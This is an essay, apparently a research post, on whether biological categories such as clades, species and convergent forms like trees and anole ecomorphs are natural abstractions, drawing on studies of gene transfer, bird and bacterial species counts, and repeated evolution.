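A single tree describes ancestry least well among bacteria and archaea, the two major groups of single-celled organisms without a nucleus. They can take up genes from distant relatives, which is called lateral gene transfer. Doolittle and Bapteste report that the bacterium *Thermotoga maritima* probably acquired about a quarter of its genes from archaea. Within a major division of bacteria, the genes that nearly all members share make up at most a fifth of any one genome.

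In 1987, Carl Woese, who used ribosomal RNA sequences to draw the first widely accepted tree of microbes, recognized that if gene transfer was rampant, a bacterium would be "an evolutionary chimera" whose different genes would give conflicting trees. He expected the problem to be small. Doolittle and Bapteste conclude that the conflict is substantial, and that even where genes don't clearly conflict, most carry too little information to show that they agree.

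Their deeper objection is that a method designed to produce trees will always produce one. If four towns lie at the corners of a square with 1 km sides, a clustering algorithm will join two neighbouring towns, then the other two, and finally the two pairs. The result looks like a family tree, although the towns have no hierarchy and the algorithm could just as well have paired them the other way.

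Researchers can check whether a set of distances fits a tree. Four points can be split into two pairs in three ways, and each way gives a sum of two distances. If the distances come from a tree, the two largest sums are equal. For the square, the sums are 2, 2 and about 2.83 km, so no tree fits the distances exactly. But researchers learn this only if they run such a check, because standard methods, as Velasco points out, assume that a tree produced the data and then look for the best one. According to Doolittle and Bapteste, joining many genes into one long sequence, a common way to strengthen a weak result, raises the apparent statistical support for a tree even when the data are random.

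Penny's experiment partly answers this objection. The method guaranteed a tree for each protein, but not that the five trees would be similar. Doolittle and Bapteste accept the tree for animals and think it would be "perverse" to claim that anyone has refuted it.

They also show that agreement between trees isn't always enough to establish descent. Grouping the *départements* of France, its administrative districts, by how many common surnames they share would produce a tree, and some of its branches would probably appear again if one used diet or speech instead. Yet no ancestral *département* ever split into the modern ones. Neighbours resemble each other in many ways because people move between them. Microbes that live together and swap genes could form similar groups for the same reason, and separate sets of genes would then yield matching trees that do not record the microbes' descent.

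Agreement between sets of data is evidence that the groups are not an artifact of the method, but showing that common descent produced them takes further evidence. The first point matters more for the natural abstraction hypothesis. Groups of *départements* that recurred in surnames, diet and speech would be reasonable candidates for natural abstractions even though they are not clades.

### The defence of the tree

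van der Gulik, Hoff and Speijer (2024), in *The contours of evolution*, reply that critics have mixed up two kinds of tree. Every cell comes from an earlier cell, so there is a tree of cells whether or not we can reconstruct it. Each gene also has a tree of its own, which may follow the cells for a long time and then jump to another branch. A web appears only when someone draws many gene trees on top of the cell tree. They compare this to languages. English has borrowed "boss" from Dutch, but linguists still draw a family tree of languages and treat the borrowed words separately.

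They also argue that the tree of cells can be recovered. Cells almost never replace some essential genes, such as those for ribosomal RNA, with genes from other species. In one recent analysis of bacteria, about two-thirds of gene transmission was from parent to offspring and one-third was lateral. They accept that branches of the tree can merge, although such mergers have been extremely rare. The cells of animals, plants and fungi descend from a merger between an archaeon and a bacterium, which joined two of the tree's oldest branches.

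Doolittle and Bapteste had anticipated much of this reply. They accept that cells divide, but argue that a tree of cells no longer explains the shared traits that Darwin wanted the tree to explain. They compare it to a family tree that follows only surnames. Such a tree can correctly connect W. Ford Doolittle to Russell Doolittle, another molecular biologist, but it traces the inheritance of well under 1% of their genomes and leaves out hundreds of other ancestors.

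The two sides' figures are easier to reconcile than their conclusions. Suppose a gene has a two-thirds chance of passing only from parent to offspring during each of five long, independent stages of history. The chance that it never moves sideways between lineages is (2/3)⁵, or about 13%. Most transmission can therefore follow the tree of cells even though most genes have moved sideways at some point. Actual histories are less regular, but the calculation shows why a figure of two-thirds doesn't settle the dispute.

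The tree's usefulness to a learner depends on how much it predicts. An animal's position on the tree is a good guide to its bones, blood and most of its genes. A bacterium's position is a fair guide to its ribosomes and cell wall, but a poor guide to whether it resists an antibiotic, because resistance genes often move between species. A doctor choosing an antibiotic would do better to group bacteria by their resistance genes. Velasco suggests treating trees as models, which can be useful without being literally true, and using more than one where necessary. Different models leave out different details, so the best one to use depends on the purpose.

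### From a history to a classification

Cladists won most of the argument with pheneticists. Biologists now routinely reconstruct ancestry before they classify. For animals, they have strong reason to believe the history they reconstruct is real, because proteins, anatomy and geography all give evidence of much the same one. Pheneticists had nothing comparable to reconstruct. People still use their methods to cluster data, but their hope of a single classification by overall similarity depended on a neutral choice of traits and weights, which nobody could supply.

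Biologists who agree on an evolutionary tree can still disagree about which groups on it to name. Ernst Mayr accepted that crocodiles are more closely related to birds than to lizards. He still wanted to keep crocodiles and lizards together as reptiles and give birds a class of their own, because birds had changed so much since they branched off. Cladists accepted the same tree but wanted to name only clades, which are groups made up of an ancestor and all its descendants. They rejected the traditional reptiles because the group, like fish, is paraphyletic, meaning that it leaves out some of its common ancestor's descendants.

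Wilkins sides with the cladists and holds that a group such as the traditional reptiles reveals only what its makers find striking. That seems too strong, since knowing that lizards and crocodiles are cold-blooded would help someone unfamiliar with them predict how either will behave on a cold morning. Whether ancestry should take priority over such similarities is a separate question about what makes one classification more natural than another. More DNA evidence would make the crocodile's place on the evolutionary tree even more certain, but Mayr and the cladists already agreed on where it belongs there.

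## Do different definitions of species pick out the same species?

Mayr and the cladists could disagree about reptiles because nothing on a family tree marks the level at which a branch should be named. Species seem to be an exception. Birds such as robins and jays mate with their own kind, and hunters in New Guinea distinguished almost the same birds as a visiting ornithologist. If there is a biological category that every learner would find, the species is a good candidate.

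Biologists have never agreed on what a species is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species* counts more than twenty prominent definitions, and *Whales, fish and Alaskan bears* (Taylor 2019) reports that two recent books each list 32. Most of these definitions combine or refine a few basic ideas.

### Four definitions

The biological species concept, which Mayr developed with the geneticist Theodosius Dobzhansky, defines a species as a group whose members can exchange genes by interbreeding with one another but not with other such groups living in the same area. *On the Importance of Being Ernst Mayr* describes it as by far the most widely used definition. However, it does not apply to organisms that reproduce without sex, and it is hard to apply to populations that never meet.

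The phylogenetic species concept defines species by their separate evolutionary histories. In the version that some ornithologists prefer, a species is a population, or set of populations, that one can tell apart from all others by at least one consistent trait, whether or not its members could breed with their neighbours.

The ecological species concept defines a species as a lineage with its own niche. A niche is roughly the pressures an environment puts on an organism and the traits and behaviour the organism uses to cope with them.

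The fourth idea is that a species is a cluster of organisms that resemble one another in form or in genes, with few or no intermediates between it and neighbouring clusters. This is close to what the pheneticists wanted, and a biologist can use it without knowing anything about mating or ancestry.

All four definitions separate a blue jay from a robin. The disagreements concern harder cases.

### The bears of three Alaskan islands

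Taylor discusses one such case, the bears of Admiralty, Baranof and Chichagof islands in Alaska, which biologists call the ABC islands. According to the genetic evidence Taylor cites, these bears descend from female polar bears that mated with male brown bears, and they can breed with both kinds. They have the fur colour and habits of brown bears, but their mitochondrial DNA, a small set of genes that animals inherit only from their mothers, resembles that of polar bears.

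This could happen through repeated mating with brown bears. The daughter of a polar bear mother and a brown bear father gets all her mitochondrial DNA from her mother, but half of her other genes from each parent. If she and her female descendants mate only with brown bears, the polar bear share of those other genes halves with each generation. After seven generations of brown bear fathers, it is below 1%, while the mitochondrial DNA still comes entirely from polar bears.

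| Definition | What the biologist checks | The ABC bears belong with |
|---|---|---|
| Interbreeding, strictly applied | Ability to breed | brown bears and polar bears |
| Interbreeding, allowing some hybrids | Whether the populations stay distinct | brown bears |
| Niche | Habitat and behaviour | brown bears |
| Cluster | Outward form | brown bears |
| Lineage, traced through mothers | Mitochondrial DNA | polar bears |
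| Lineage, traced through most genes | The rest of the DNA | brown bears |

Taylor compares only interbreeding and niche, and argues that each grouping suits a different explanation. A biologist explaining how polar bear DNA got into a brown-furred bear has to consider every population that could have contributed genes. A biologist explaining how bears cope with life in the high Arctic should leave out the ABC bears, because they don't live there.

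The result for interbreeding is less secure than Taylor suggests. If the ABC bears are the same species as both brown bears and polar bears, then brown bears and polar bears are one species, which few zoologists would accept. Defenders of Mayr's definition usually allow some hybrids as long as the two populations keep their differences. By that standard, the ABC bears are brown bears with a few polar bear ancestors. A single definition can therefore give two answers, depending on how much interbreeding it allows or which genes the biologist traces.

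### Stages of a separation

The definitions all treat species as lineages that evolve separately, as de Queiroz (2005) argues in *A Unified Concept of Species and Its Consequences*. They differ over what else a lineage needs to count as a species, such as a distinguishing trait or an inability to breed with its relatives. De Queiroz would drop these extra requirements and treat each property as evidence that two lineages have separated.

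The properties that different definitions require tend to appear at different times. Suppose a new river divides a population of squirrels. At first the squirrels on the two banks look alike and could breed if they met. Later, the squirrels on one bank might develop darker tails, then depend on different food, and eventually lose the ability to produce fertile young with those on the other. A biologist who requires only a consistent visible difference will recognise two species long before one who requires infertile hybrids. Once all the changes have happened, both biologists will count two species.

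We can calculate part of this sequence from incomplete lineage sorting. In a new species with 10,000 breeding members, half of them female, two copies of an ordinary gene have a 1 in 20,000 chance of meeting in a common ancestor in each generation we trace them back. Only the 5,000 females pass on mitochondrial DNA, so the chance for two copies of it is 1 in 5,000. The table shows how often two copies from the same species still haven't met by the time we trace them back to the split.

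| Generations since the split | Ordinary genes | Mitochondrial DNA |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 78% | 37% |
| 20,000 | 37% | 2% |
| 100,000 | 0.7% | practically 0% |

After one species splits into two, some gene copies in one species can still be more closely related to copies in the other, which can blur the boundary between them. After 20,000 generations, a biologist who looks at mitochondrial DNA will usually find two distinct lineages, while one who looks at nuclear genes will still find a lot of overlap. After 100,000 generations, both will find two distinct lineages.

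The 16 butterfly species in the group *Polygonia* show something similar in nature. *Timing major conflict between mitochondrial and nuclear genes in species relationships* compared six stretches of their DNA but could not work out all the relationships between them, mainly because mitochondrial and nuclear genes gave conflicting results. Six of the species separated so long ago that nobody would question their status as species. Others split more recently, and one of them may still hybridise with a relative.

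De Queiroz's proposal explains why biologists disagree, but it doesn't specify how separate two lineages have to be to count as different species. *One species or four?*, a paper on fishes of the American tropics, argues that biologists would still disagree about which groups are species even if they had documented all of life's diversity. That seems right if separation is gradual, because more data would show how far two populations have separated, but not how much separation is enough.

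### How many birds are there?

Agapow, Bininda-Emonds and colleagues (2004), in *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies*, collected cases in which biologists had classified the same group of organisms under a phylogenetic definition of species and under another definition. The phylogenetic surveys recognised 48% more species. Dividing the same organisms among more species leaves the average species with about a third fewer members, so some species may look endangered only because of the definition.

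The difference seems to be larger for birds. In *How Many Kinds of Birds Are There and Why Does It Matter?* (2016), Barrowclough, Cracraft and colleagues drew 200 species at random from a list of 9,159 that reflected Mayr's concept. They examined museum specimens from across each species' range and counted the populations that differed from the others in plumage pattern, colour or shape, ignoring slight differences in size and shade. The average was 1.97 populations per species, which gives 18,043 species over the whole list (95% confidence interval about 15,800 to 20,500). Published studies of mitochondrial DNA in 437 species gave a higher average of 2.4 lineages. Those species were not a random sample, since geneticists tend to choose birds they already suspect of having several lineages. Mitochondrial DNA also separates early, which could raise the average too.

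The doubling partly reflects the history of ornithology. Twentieth-century editors who followed Mayr demoted many birds from species to subspecies, and zoologists in other fields did this less.

Of the 200 species sampled from the old list, 118 (59%) contained only one distinguishable population, so both definitions recognise the same birds as a species. The other 82 were each split into two or more phylogenetic species, and one was split into 11. As a result, the 118 undivided species make up only 30% of the roughly 394 phylogenetic species in the sample.

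The two lists are at least compatible, since each phylogenetic species lies within one biological species. In natural latent terms, the finer classification therefore determines the coarser one. But this follows partly from the method, because Barrowclough and colleagues looked for divisions within species and not for groups that cut across them.

Critics have worried that different ornithologists would split birds differently. Three of the researchers each examined a third of the sample and found averages of 1.66, 1.77 and 2.48, and the three sets of counts did not differ significantly. Barrowclough and colleagues take this as a sign that ornithologists apply the definition fairly consistently. The evidence is weak, mainly because no two researchers judged the same bird, so we can't tell whether they would have drawn the same boundaries. The averages also give quite different totals when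 applied to all 9,159 species, from about 15,200 species at the lowest to about 22,700 at the highest.

A better sign is that the number of populations they found in each species correlated at 0.76 with the number of subspecies earlier ornithologists had named. But there were only about half as many populations as subspecies. Some of the old subspecies were arbitrary divisions of a gradual change, as when birds get steadily paler from one end of their range to the other.

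### Clusters in plants and animals

Such gradients raise the possibility that species are arbitrary divisions too. Many botanists have thought so, usually citing dandelions, blackberries and oaks. Rieseberg, Wood and Baack (2006), in *The nature of plant species*, tested this by collecting 218 studies. These studies had measured many traits in several populations of each species and grouped the specimens statistically, as the pheneticists recommended.

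Among genera in which a study had covered at least five species, 83% of the 30 plant genera and 88% of the nine animal genera contained distinct clusters with no overlap. But only 53% of named plant species and 52% of named animal species corresponded to exactly one cluster. In most of the mismatches, taxonomists had divided a single cluster into several species, perhaps because they relied on one or two conspicuous traits.

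Rieseberg and colleagues then asked whether the named species could interbreed. For each pair of species, they divided the success of crosses between the two by the success of crosses within each species. A species counted as reproductively independent if this ratio was low, usually below 0.8, for every relative tested. In 37 groups of plants with both kinds of data, 71% of named species and 75% of clusters met this standard. Taxonomists' judgement and statistical clustering did about equally well at finding reproductively independent groups, although they often drew different boundaries.

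In a larger comparison, 70% of plant species passed but only 39% of animal species did, and birds did worst. Zoologists had expected the opposite. But the test covers only what happens after mating, and many animal species stay separate because they don't mate with each other. Two birds with different songs may never pair up in the wild, even if their young would be healthy.

The results are averages over very different groups, and the studies included far too many plants that reproduce without sex, which are notoriously hard to classify. Some plants that reproduce sexually are also hard to classify. In *An integrative genomic and phenomic analysis*, Jacobs, Grundler and colleagues (2021) collected hundreds of specimens of *Escallonia*, a South American group with 40 named species, and found that the names poorly matched the variation in form and genes.

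### A gap among the bacteria

Bacteria are a harder test because they divide without mating and many take up genes from distant relatives, so their genomes could easily form a continuous range. Jain, Rodriguez-R and colleagues (2018), in *High throughput ANI analysis of 90K prokaryotic genomes reveals clear species boundaries*, concluded that the genomes fall into distinct groups. The researchers compared about 90,000 genomes of bacteria and archaea in pairs, calculating how much of the DNA sequence matched in the genes that both had. Only 0.2% of the 8 billion comparisons gave a match between 83% and 95%.

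A cut-off at 95% also closely matched the named species. Of the pairs with the same species name, 98.5% were above it, and 93.1% of the pairs above it had the same name. Most of the exceptions paired *Escherichia coli* with *Shigella*. Their genomes are very similar, but microbiologists name them separately, largely because *Shigella* causes dysentery. The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks because microbiologists were already using the 95% cut-off, and before it an equivalent laboratory test, to decide which bacteria to name as species.

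Murray, Gao and Wu (2021), in *Re-evaluating the evidence for a universal genetic boundary among microbial species*, objected that the gap could come from the choice of bacteria. Close relatives are rare in any large collection. A database with ten genomes from each of 1,000 species contains nearly 50 million pairs, and only 45,000 of them, or 0.09%, come from the same species. The 0.2% figure for moderately close relatives is therefore unsurprising. Murray and colleagues also simulated lineages that branched at a steady rate, with no real gap, and found that just 0.11% of pairs fell between 83% and 95%.

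Medical laboratories also sequence the same few species repeatedly, and the database included more than 5,000 genomes of *E. coli*. To imitate this, Murray and colleagues gave 30 of their 3,000 simulated lineages two nearly identical relatives each. This produced a separate peak of very similar pairs, with a gap beside it. When they tested the 95% cut-off on 3,000 varied genomes, its agreement with species names fell to 73.4% on the first measure and 83.3% on the second.

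In their reply to Murray's group, Rodriguez-R, Jain and colleagues (2021) used evidence that does not depend on which bacteria people grow. Researchers can sequence all the DNA in a sample of water or soil and compare the fragments with a known genome. Most fragments from related bacteria match it by either more than 95% or less than 90%, and intermediate fragments are scarce. Rodriguez-R and colleagues also accept that the boundary varies between groups. It lies at around 90–92% for some marine microbes, while the bacteria that cause anthrax are all more than 99% alike.

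This seems a good answer to the objection that the clusters are an artifact of the laboratory, but accepting it means accepting much of what Murray and colleagues said about a universal boundary. It also applies mainly to bacteria living in the same place, and combining samples from many places might fill the gap. *Geographic population structure and distinct intra-population dynamics of globally abundant freshwater bacteria* found distinct clusters even when samples from different continents were combined, whereas earlier work on marine microbes had suggested a more continuous range.

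Later studies have looked at individual species. *Relating ecological diversity to genetic discontinuity across bacterial species* ranked 210,129 genomes by their similarity to one representative of each species. For *Acinetobacter baumannii*, a cause of hospital infections, similarity fell from 97.3% at the 4,968th genome to 93.3% at the next. The size of the drop varied widely between species. *Helicobacter pylori*, which causes stomach ulcers, had no clear drop, possibly because its members exchange DNA often.

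Gene exchange can also hold a species together. *Microbial species and intraspecies units exist and are maintained by ecological cohesiveness* (Conrad, Brink and colleagues, 2024) examines *E. coli* and a bacterium from Spanish salt ponds. When two genomes are 97% alike, copying 1,000 DNA letters from one to the other removes about 30 differences. Conrad and colleagues estimated that such copying affected the genomes at least twice as much as new mutations did, and that it occurred throughout the genome. Members of the same genetic cluster also tended to become common or rare at the same times, which suggests that they share a niche. In these two species, gene exchange, niche and genetic similarity all seem to pick out the same groups.

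*An ANI gap within bacterial species*, by members of the same team, reports another gap inside species, so not every gap marks a species boundary. Across 330 species, only 235,527 pairs of genomes were between 99.2% and 99.8% alike, when an even spread would have put about 642,000 there. A learner who knew nothing about taxonomy and looked for gaps might find both gaps, and would have no obvious reason to treat the wider one as more important.

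The bacterial cut-off doesn't work for animals either. Humans and chimpanzees are about 98.5% alike on this measure, so a 95% rule would make them one species. *Genomic divergence across the tree of life* (Hart, Moran and Ochman, 2025) examined 762 species of animals, plants, fungi and single-celled organisms with a nucleus. In 633 of them, every genome was at least 99% identical to the species' reference genome. Hart and colleagues attribute the difference to how genes move. Bacteria can swap versions of a gene only if their DNA is similar enough to line up, while a change in one or two genes can be enough to stop animals from interbreeding.

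### Species by committee

Biologists who need a single list can settle their disagreements by discussion. For years, several organisations published rival lists of the world's birds. In June 2025, a working group that included editors of the main lists released a unified list, AviList, with 11,131 species. That is well above the 9,159 on the list that Barrowclough and colleagues used, but far below their estimate of 18,043. In August 2025, the International Union for Conservation of Nature, which assesses extinction risk, recognised four species of giraffe instead of one, after a review of genetic studies, skulls and geography. Earlier proposals had ranged from one species to eight. Different kinds of giraffe can interbreed in zoos, so a strict test of interbreeding would have kept them as one species.

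When people agree on species because they all use the same committee's list, their agreement is almost no evidence that the categories are natural. A committee set up to produce one list will produce one whether there is one sensible way to divide the birds or several, and people who would have drawn a line elsewhere accept the decision.

The members' opinions before they met would be more informative. If several ornithologists had separately recognised the same bird as a species, the committee had nothing to settle, and their earlier agreement is some evidence. The 200 species that Barrowclough and colleagues sampled from the 1986 list give a rough idea of how common this is. In a checklist from 2013 and 2014, 28 of them had changed, mostly by splitting, and 172 had not, despite a quarter of a century of work on DNA. But the later editors had read the earlier lists, so their classifications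 weren't independent.

The options a committee considers are also informative. The giraffe specialists argued about how finely to divide giraffes, but nobody suggested a species made up of some giraffes and some okapis. The committee voted only among the options that the animals' similarities and differences left open.

### Old splits and recent ones

If de Queiroz is right, the definitions should agree about lineages that separated long ago and disagree about those that separated recently or still exchange genes. North American birds fit this prediction well. *Comprehensive DNA barcode coverage of North American birds* (Kerr, Stoeckle and colleagues, 2007) compared a short standard stretch of mitochondrial DNA in 643 species. For 94% of the species, the sequences formed a separate cluster. The remaining species fell into small sets of close relatives, most of which hybridise regularly.

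Northern birds may make birds in general seem easier to classify than they are. In the mitochondrial studies that Barrowclough and colleagues collected, the average species contained 1.4 lineages at 50° north but 3.5 near the equator. They did not sort their species by age, so we can't tell from their figures whether the 59% of species that were left undivided are the ones that separated longest ago.

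The plant and animal data give mixed support to the idea that interbreeding blurs species. Rieseberg and colleagues found that plant species matched clusters better in genera whose species were harder to cross, although this accounted for only 22% of the variation. Yet present-day hybridisation made no significant difference to the match. They suggest that this is because hybrids usually breed with one of the parent species, so their descendants come to resemble that species.

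The stages don't always come in the same order either. A plant that inherits extra sets of chromosomes may look exactly like its parents' species but be unable to breed with it. Such a plant immediately counts as a new species under a definition based on interbreeding, but may never count as one under a definition based on appearance. Birds tend to show the opposite order, since many can still produce fertile hybrids long after their plumage and songs have diverged. For organisms that never have sex, the interbreeding definition is no use, however old the split. The age of a separation is therefore a fair guide to whether the definitions will agree, but only among organisms that reproduce in similar ways.

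This pattern is roughly what we would expect from the mathematics of natural latents. When two lineages have been apart for long enough, a biologist can identify a specimen's species from any one of its mitochondrial DNA, its other genes or its body, so the species comes close to satisfying redundancy. In the ABC bears, however, the fur indicates one species and the mitochondrial DNA another, so a biologist can't infer the same species name from both.

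## Is a form that evolved many times a natural category?

A lineage, such as a species, begins only once, but the tree form has evolved many times. Even people who know nothing about plant evolution agree that an oak and a pine are both trees.

Wilkins judged a classification by its predictive power, and we can apply the same test to any form that has evolved repeatedly. The test is how much else we can predict about an organism once we know it belongs to the group. The traits that define the group, such as wood in trees, don't count.

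### Trees and crabs

Eukaryote Writes Blog's *There's no such thing as a tree (phylogenetically)* defines a tree as a big, long-lived, self-supporting plant with leaves and wood. Such plants do not form a clade. The common ancestor of the maple and the mulberry is also an ancestor of the stinging nettle and the strawberry, so any clade that contains those two trees also contains two plants that are not trees.

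Plant lineages both gain and lose wood. Among the native plants of the Canary Islands, woodiness evolved independently at least 38 times. Botanists think the ancestor of all flowering plants was woody, and if so, many familiar herbs descend from woody plants.

Herbs may become woody fairly easily. A young tree starts as a soft green shoot, much like a herb, and only later thickens and adds wood. When researchers disabled a couple of genes that control flowering in *Arabidopsis*, a small cress, and altered its light to imitate summer, it grew a woody stem, which the species doesn't normally have. One reader of the blog therefore suggested that the Canary Island plants had merely switched old genes back on. If so, the 38 cases are weaker evidence that any lineage would evolve wood, because these plants already had most of what they needed to make it.

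People everywhere may have the concept of a tree because it is useful for prediction. Someone who knows that a plant is a tree can expect it to be there next year, to cast shade and perhaps to bear a climber's weight, but can't predict what its flowers look like or whether its fruit is poisonous. If they know instead that the plant belongs to the rose family, they can predict that its flowers probably have five petals and many stamens, but not whether it is a tree, since the family includes both apple trees and strawberry plants.

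Crabs are a similar case among animals. A broad, flat body with the abdomen folded underneath has evolved at least five times in crustaceans. King crabs, for example, descend from hermit crabs and are not closely related to the true crabs. The shape is a poor guide to how the animal feeds, since porcelain crabs filter plankton while many true crabs hunt or scavenge. All these lineages belong to two neighbouring branches of the crustaceans, so their ancestors had much the same body parts.

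### What a plant's size predicts

In *The global spectrum of plant form and function*, Díaz and colleagues (2016) looked for traits that correlate across the world's vascular plants, the group that includes ferns, conifers and flowering plants. Their data covered 46,085 species from 423 families and six traits: adult height, stem density, leaf area, leaf mass per unit of area, leaf nitrogen, and seed or spore mass.

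Two axes captured three-quarters of the variation in these traits. They could have captured only a third if the traits varied independently and had equal weight. One axis reflects the size of the whole plant and its parts. The other, which ecologists call the leaf economics spectrum, runs from thin, nitrogen-rich leaves, which take few resources to make, to tough, long-lived ones.

According to *Aboveground and belowground sizes are aligned in the unified spectrum*, the size axis captures the division between herbaceous and woody plants. "Tree" therefore passes the test for some traits that don't define it. If a plant is a tree, for example, its seeds are probably heavier than a typical herb's. But size does little to predict a plant's position on the leaf axis. Birch trees drop their thin leaves every autumn, while holly trees keep their tough ones for years.

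However, English speakers who call some willows trees and others bushes may be dividing a continuous range of sizes at a convenient point. A natural abstraction can be a quantity rather than a category, as the temperature of a gas is, and size may be a better candidate than "tree". Learners could then agree about which plants are more tree-like without agreeing about where trees begin.

### Lizards on four islands

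The *Anolis* lizards, or anoles, of Cuba, Hispaniola, Jamaica and Puerto Rico are the best-studied example of repeated evolution. Biologists sort most of them into six types, called ecomorphs, which are named after where the lizards live: trunk-ground, trunk, trunk-crown, crown-giant, twig and grass-bush. Trunk-ground anoles perch head down near the base of a tree and have long legs for chasing insects on the ground. Twig anoles have short legs and creep. Someone who has learned the types on Puerto Rico can predict a Cuban anole's build and the way it moves from where it perches.

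In *Historical contingency and determinism in replicated adaptive radiations of island lizards* (1998), Losos, Jackman and colleagues asked whether each type had evolved once and then spread to the other islands. They built a family tree from more than 1,400 letters of mitochondrial DNA. If each of the six types had evolved only once, five changes of type would have been enough. The best tree required at least 17, and they statistically ruled out any tree with fewer than 15. With two possible exceptions, lizards of the same type on different islands were not close relatives.

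A group with more than a hundred species will contain some look-alikes by chance. Mahler, Ingram and colleagues raised this problem in a conference talk, *Testing for exceptional among-island convergence in Greater Antillean Anolis*, and tested whether chance could explain the look-alikes among these lizards in *Exceptional Convergence on the Macroevolutionary Landscape in Island Lizard Radiations* (2013). They measured 100 of the islands' 119 *Anolis* species, using traits such as leg length and the number of sticky pads on the toes (Yong, *Lookalike Lizards and the Predictability of Evolution*, 2013). For each species they found the most similar one on another island. On average, these matches were much closer than those that arose by chance in simulations.

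The match between islands has exceptions. Jonathan Losos's *Replaying The Tape Of Life* (Anole Annals, 2013) notes that Jamaica has no grass-bush anoles and that neither Jamaica nor Puerto Rico has trunk anoles. Cuba has a group of snail-crushing anoles with no counterpart elsewhere.

The six types also came from biologists who already knew the lizards. In *The existence and evolution of morphotypes in Anolis lizards*, Poe and Anderson (2019) instead used a clustering algorithm to find the groups. They gave it nine measurements of 336 species from the islands and the American mainland. Four numbers of groups met their statistical criteria, and they acknowledge that any cut-off is arbitrary.

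| Groups recognised | Mainland only | Islands only | Both | Both, if location were random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6.4 |
| 18 | 4 | 5 | 9 | 14.3 |
| 27 | 6 | 5 | 16 | 21.4 |
| 73 | 22 | 23 | 28 | 49.7 |

Some familiar types still appeared as groups. When the algorithm stopped at 27 groups, one consisted of the Caribbean crown-giants, and when it stopped at 18, one combined twig anoles from the islands with similar lizards from the mainland. But the algorithm can also stop at 8 groups or at 73, so it does not give six types any special status. Many groups were also confined to one region, probably because new species tend to evolve from neighbouring species and resemble them.

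Biologists usually measure traits close to those that define the types, so a stricter test needs other traits. For *Plasticity and evolutionary convergence in the locomotor skeleton of Greater Antillean Anolis* (2020), Feiner, Jackson and colleagues scanned 259 male lizards from 95 species and recorded 132 features of their shoulders, hips and limb bones. Across all features together, lizards of the same type were not significantly more alike than their ancestry would predict.

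The differences between types were more consistent. We can list how trunk-ground and twig anoles differ in each feature on Cuba, do the same for Hispaniola, and treat each list as an arrow. The angle between the two arrows is 0° if the types differ in the same way on both islands, and 90° if the differences are unrelated. The average angle over 53 such comparisons was 54°, which means that the differences on one island account for about a third of those on the other (cos² 54° ≈ 0.35). The researchers could rule out 90° in all but one comparison, and 0° in all but five.

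An anole's type therefore predicts its general proportions well and the rest of its skeleton moderately well. Trunk anoles are the least distinctive type. Feiner and colleagues found only three features that were unusually similar among trunk anoles, compared with 15 among crown-giants. *A new, fast method to search for morphological convergence with shape data* found significant convergence in every type except trunk anoles.

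### Birds' bodies and birds' diets

In 2020 Alex Pigot, Joseph Tobias and colleagues tested the link between form and way of life across nearly all the world's birds. They visited museums to measure the beaks, wings, tails and legs of almost 10,000 species, as Dunning describes in *Global database of all bird species shows how body shape predicts lifestyle*. Using nine measurements per species, including body mass, a statistical model predicted with 70% to 85% accuracy what a bird eats and how it finds its food.

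Nearly half of all bird species eat mainly insects and other invertebrates, so guessing that diet for every bird would be right nearly half the time. The model does much better. The measurements also predicted ways of life better than relatedness did, which suggests that the model's success doesn't come only from relatives tending to share both a body and a diet. Of 91 pairs of bird families with closely matching bodies, only nine were each other's closest relatives. Auks, which include puffins, match penguins because both swim after fish, although they evolved in opposite hemispheres.

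Studies of single body parts have found much weaker links with diet. Jen Bright and colleagues (2016) found that size and the tendency of the beak and the rest of the skull to change shape together accounted for almost 80% of the variation in skull shape among birds of prey, which left little for diet to explain. In *Macroevolutionary drivers of morphological disparity in the avian quadrate*, Kuo, Navalón and colleagues (2024) found no significant association between feeding and the shape of the quadrate, the bone that connects a bird's lower jaw to its skull.

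Birds can also use similar beaks differently. Several Hawaiian honeycreepers have long, down-curved beaks. *Cranial shape evolution in adaptive radiations of birds* reports that the iiwi and the Hawaii mamo used theirs to drink nectar, while the akialoas, which evolved the shape separately, used theirs to pick insects out of bark. Grouping these birds by beak shape alone would be a poor way to predict their diet.

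These results are compatible with Pigot's. Diet may cause little of the variation in beaks and still leave enough traces across the whole body for a model to predict diet from them. Predicting a bird's beak from its diet works less well. Warblers, woodpeckers and swallows all eat insects, for example, but have very different beaks.

Zelditch et al. (2017), in *Rare ecomorphological convergence on a complex adaptive landscape*, found much the same in squirrel jaws. Lineages rarely converged on both diet and jaw shape, and those that did usually had a demanding diet. Similar jaws evolved about as often in squirrels with different diets as in squirrels with the same diet. This is possible because jaws of different shapes can handle the same diet well enough, and a versatile jaw can handle several diets.

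Loss of flight has more predictable effects. The rails are a family of more than 130 bird species, over 30 of which cannot fly. In *Convergent morphological responses to loss of flight in rails* (2020), Gaspar, Gibb and Trewick compared flying and flightless species. They found that flightless lineages that were not close relatives had all evolved smaller wings and breastbones, wider hips and sturdier thigh bones. The category "flightless rail" therefore supports predictions across the skeleton, probably because a bird that never flies saves energy by growing smaller wings and a smaller breastbone. The category "insect-eater" supports fewer predictions, because animals catch insects in many different ways.

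### Ocean microbes and a hearing gene

Microbes have few visible features, but biologists can group them by the chemical reactions they carry out. In 2016 Stilianos Louca, Laura Wegener Parfrey and Michael Doebeli sorted more than 30,000 kinds of marine bacteria and archaea into functional groups, such as those that get energy from light. They compared communities from across the world's oceans. Conditions in the water strongly predicted which functional groups were common, but only weakly predicted which microbes made up each group.

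An oceanographer who wants to know what is happening in a patch of sea would therefore learn more from the functional groups than from a list of lineages. Part of the groups' advantage may be statistical. If 100 equally common species each fluctuate independently by 50%, their total fluctuates by only 5%, so any large group looks steadier than its members. But averaging can't create a response to the environment that the members don't share. A more serious weakness is that the researchers inferred functions largely from what related microbes do in the laboratory. Microbes often swap genes, so some of those inferences are probably wrong.

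Shared function can also produce a misleading family tree. Prestin is a protein that helps the inner ear amplify sound, and mammals that echolocate depend on it to hear very high pitches. In 2010 Li, Liu and colleagues reported that a tree built from prestin groups dolphins with echolocating bats instead of with cows, their closer relatives. Similar demands on hearing had evidently led to some of the same changes in the protein.

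The genetic similarity between dolphins and echolocating bats doesn't seem to extend far beyond hearing. Gregg Thomas and Matthew Hahn checked thousands of genes in 2015 and found no more matching changes between the dolphin and an echolocating bat than between the bat and a cow. A biologist who had sequenced only prestin would get the family tree wrong but would have a reasonable classification of mammals by their hearing. That classification would predict little about the animals' teeth, limbs or blood. Penny's comparison of five proteins guards against this mistake, because the other proteins would not support the same tree.

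### Evolution as a repeated search

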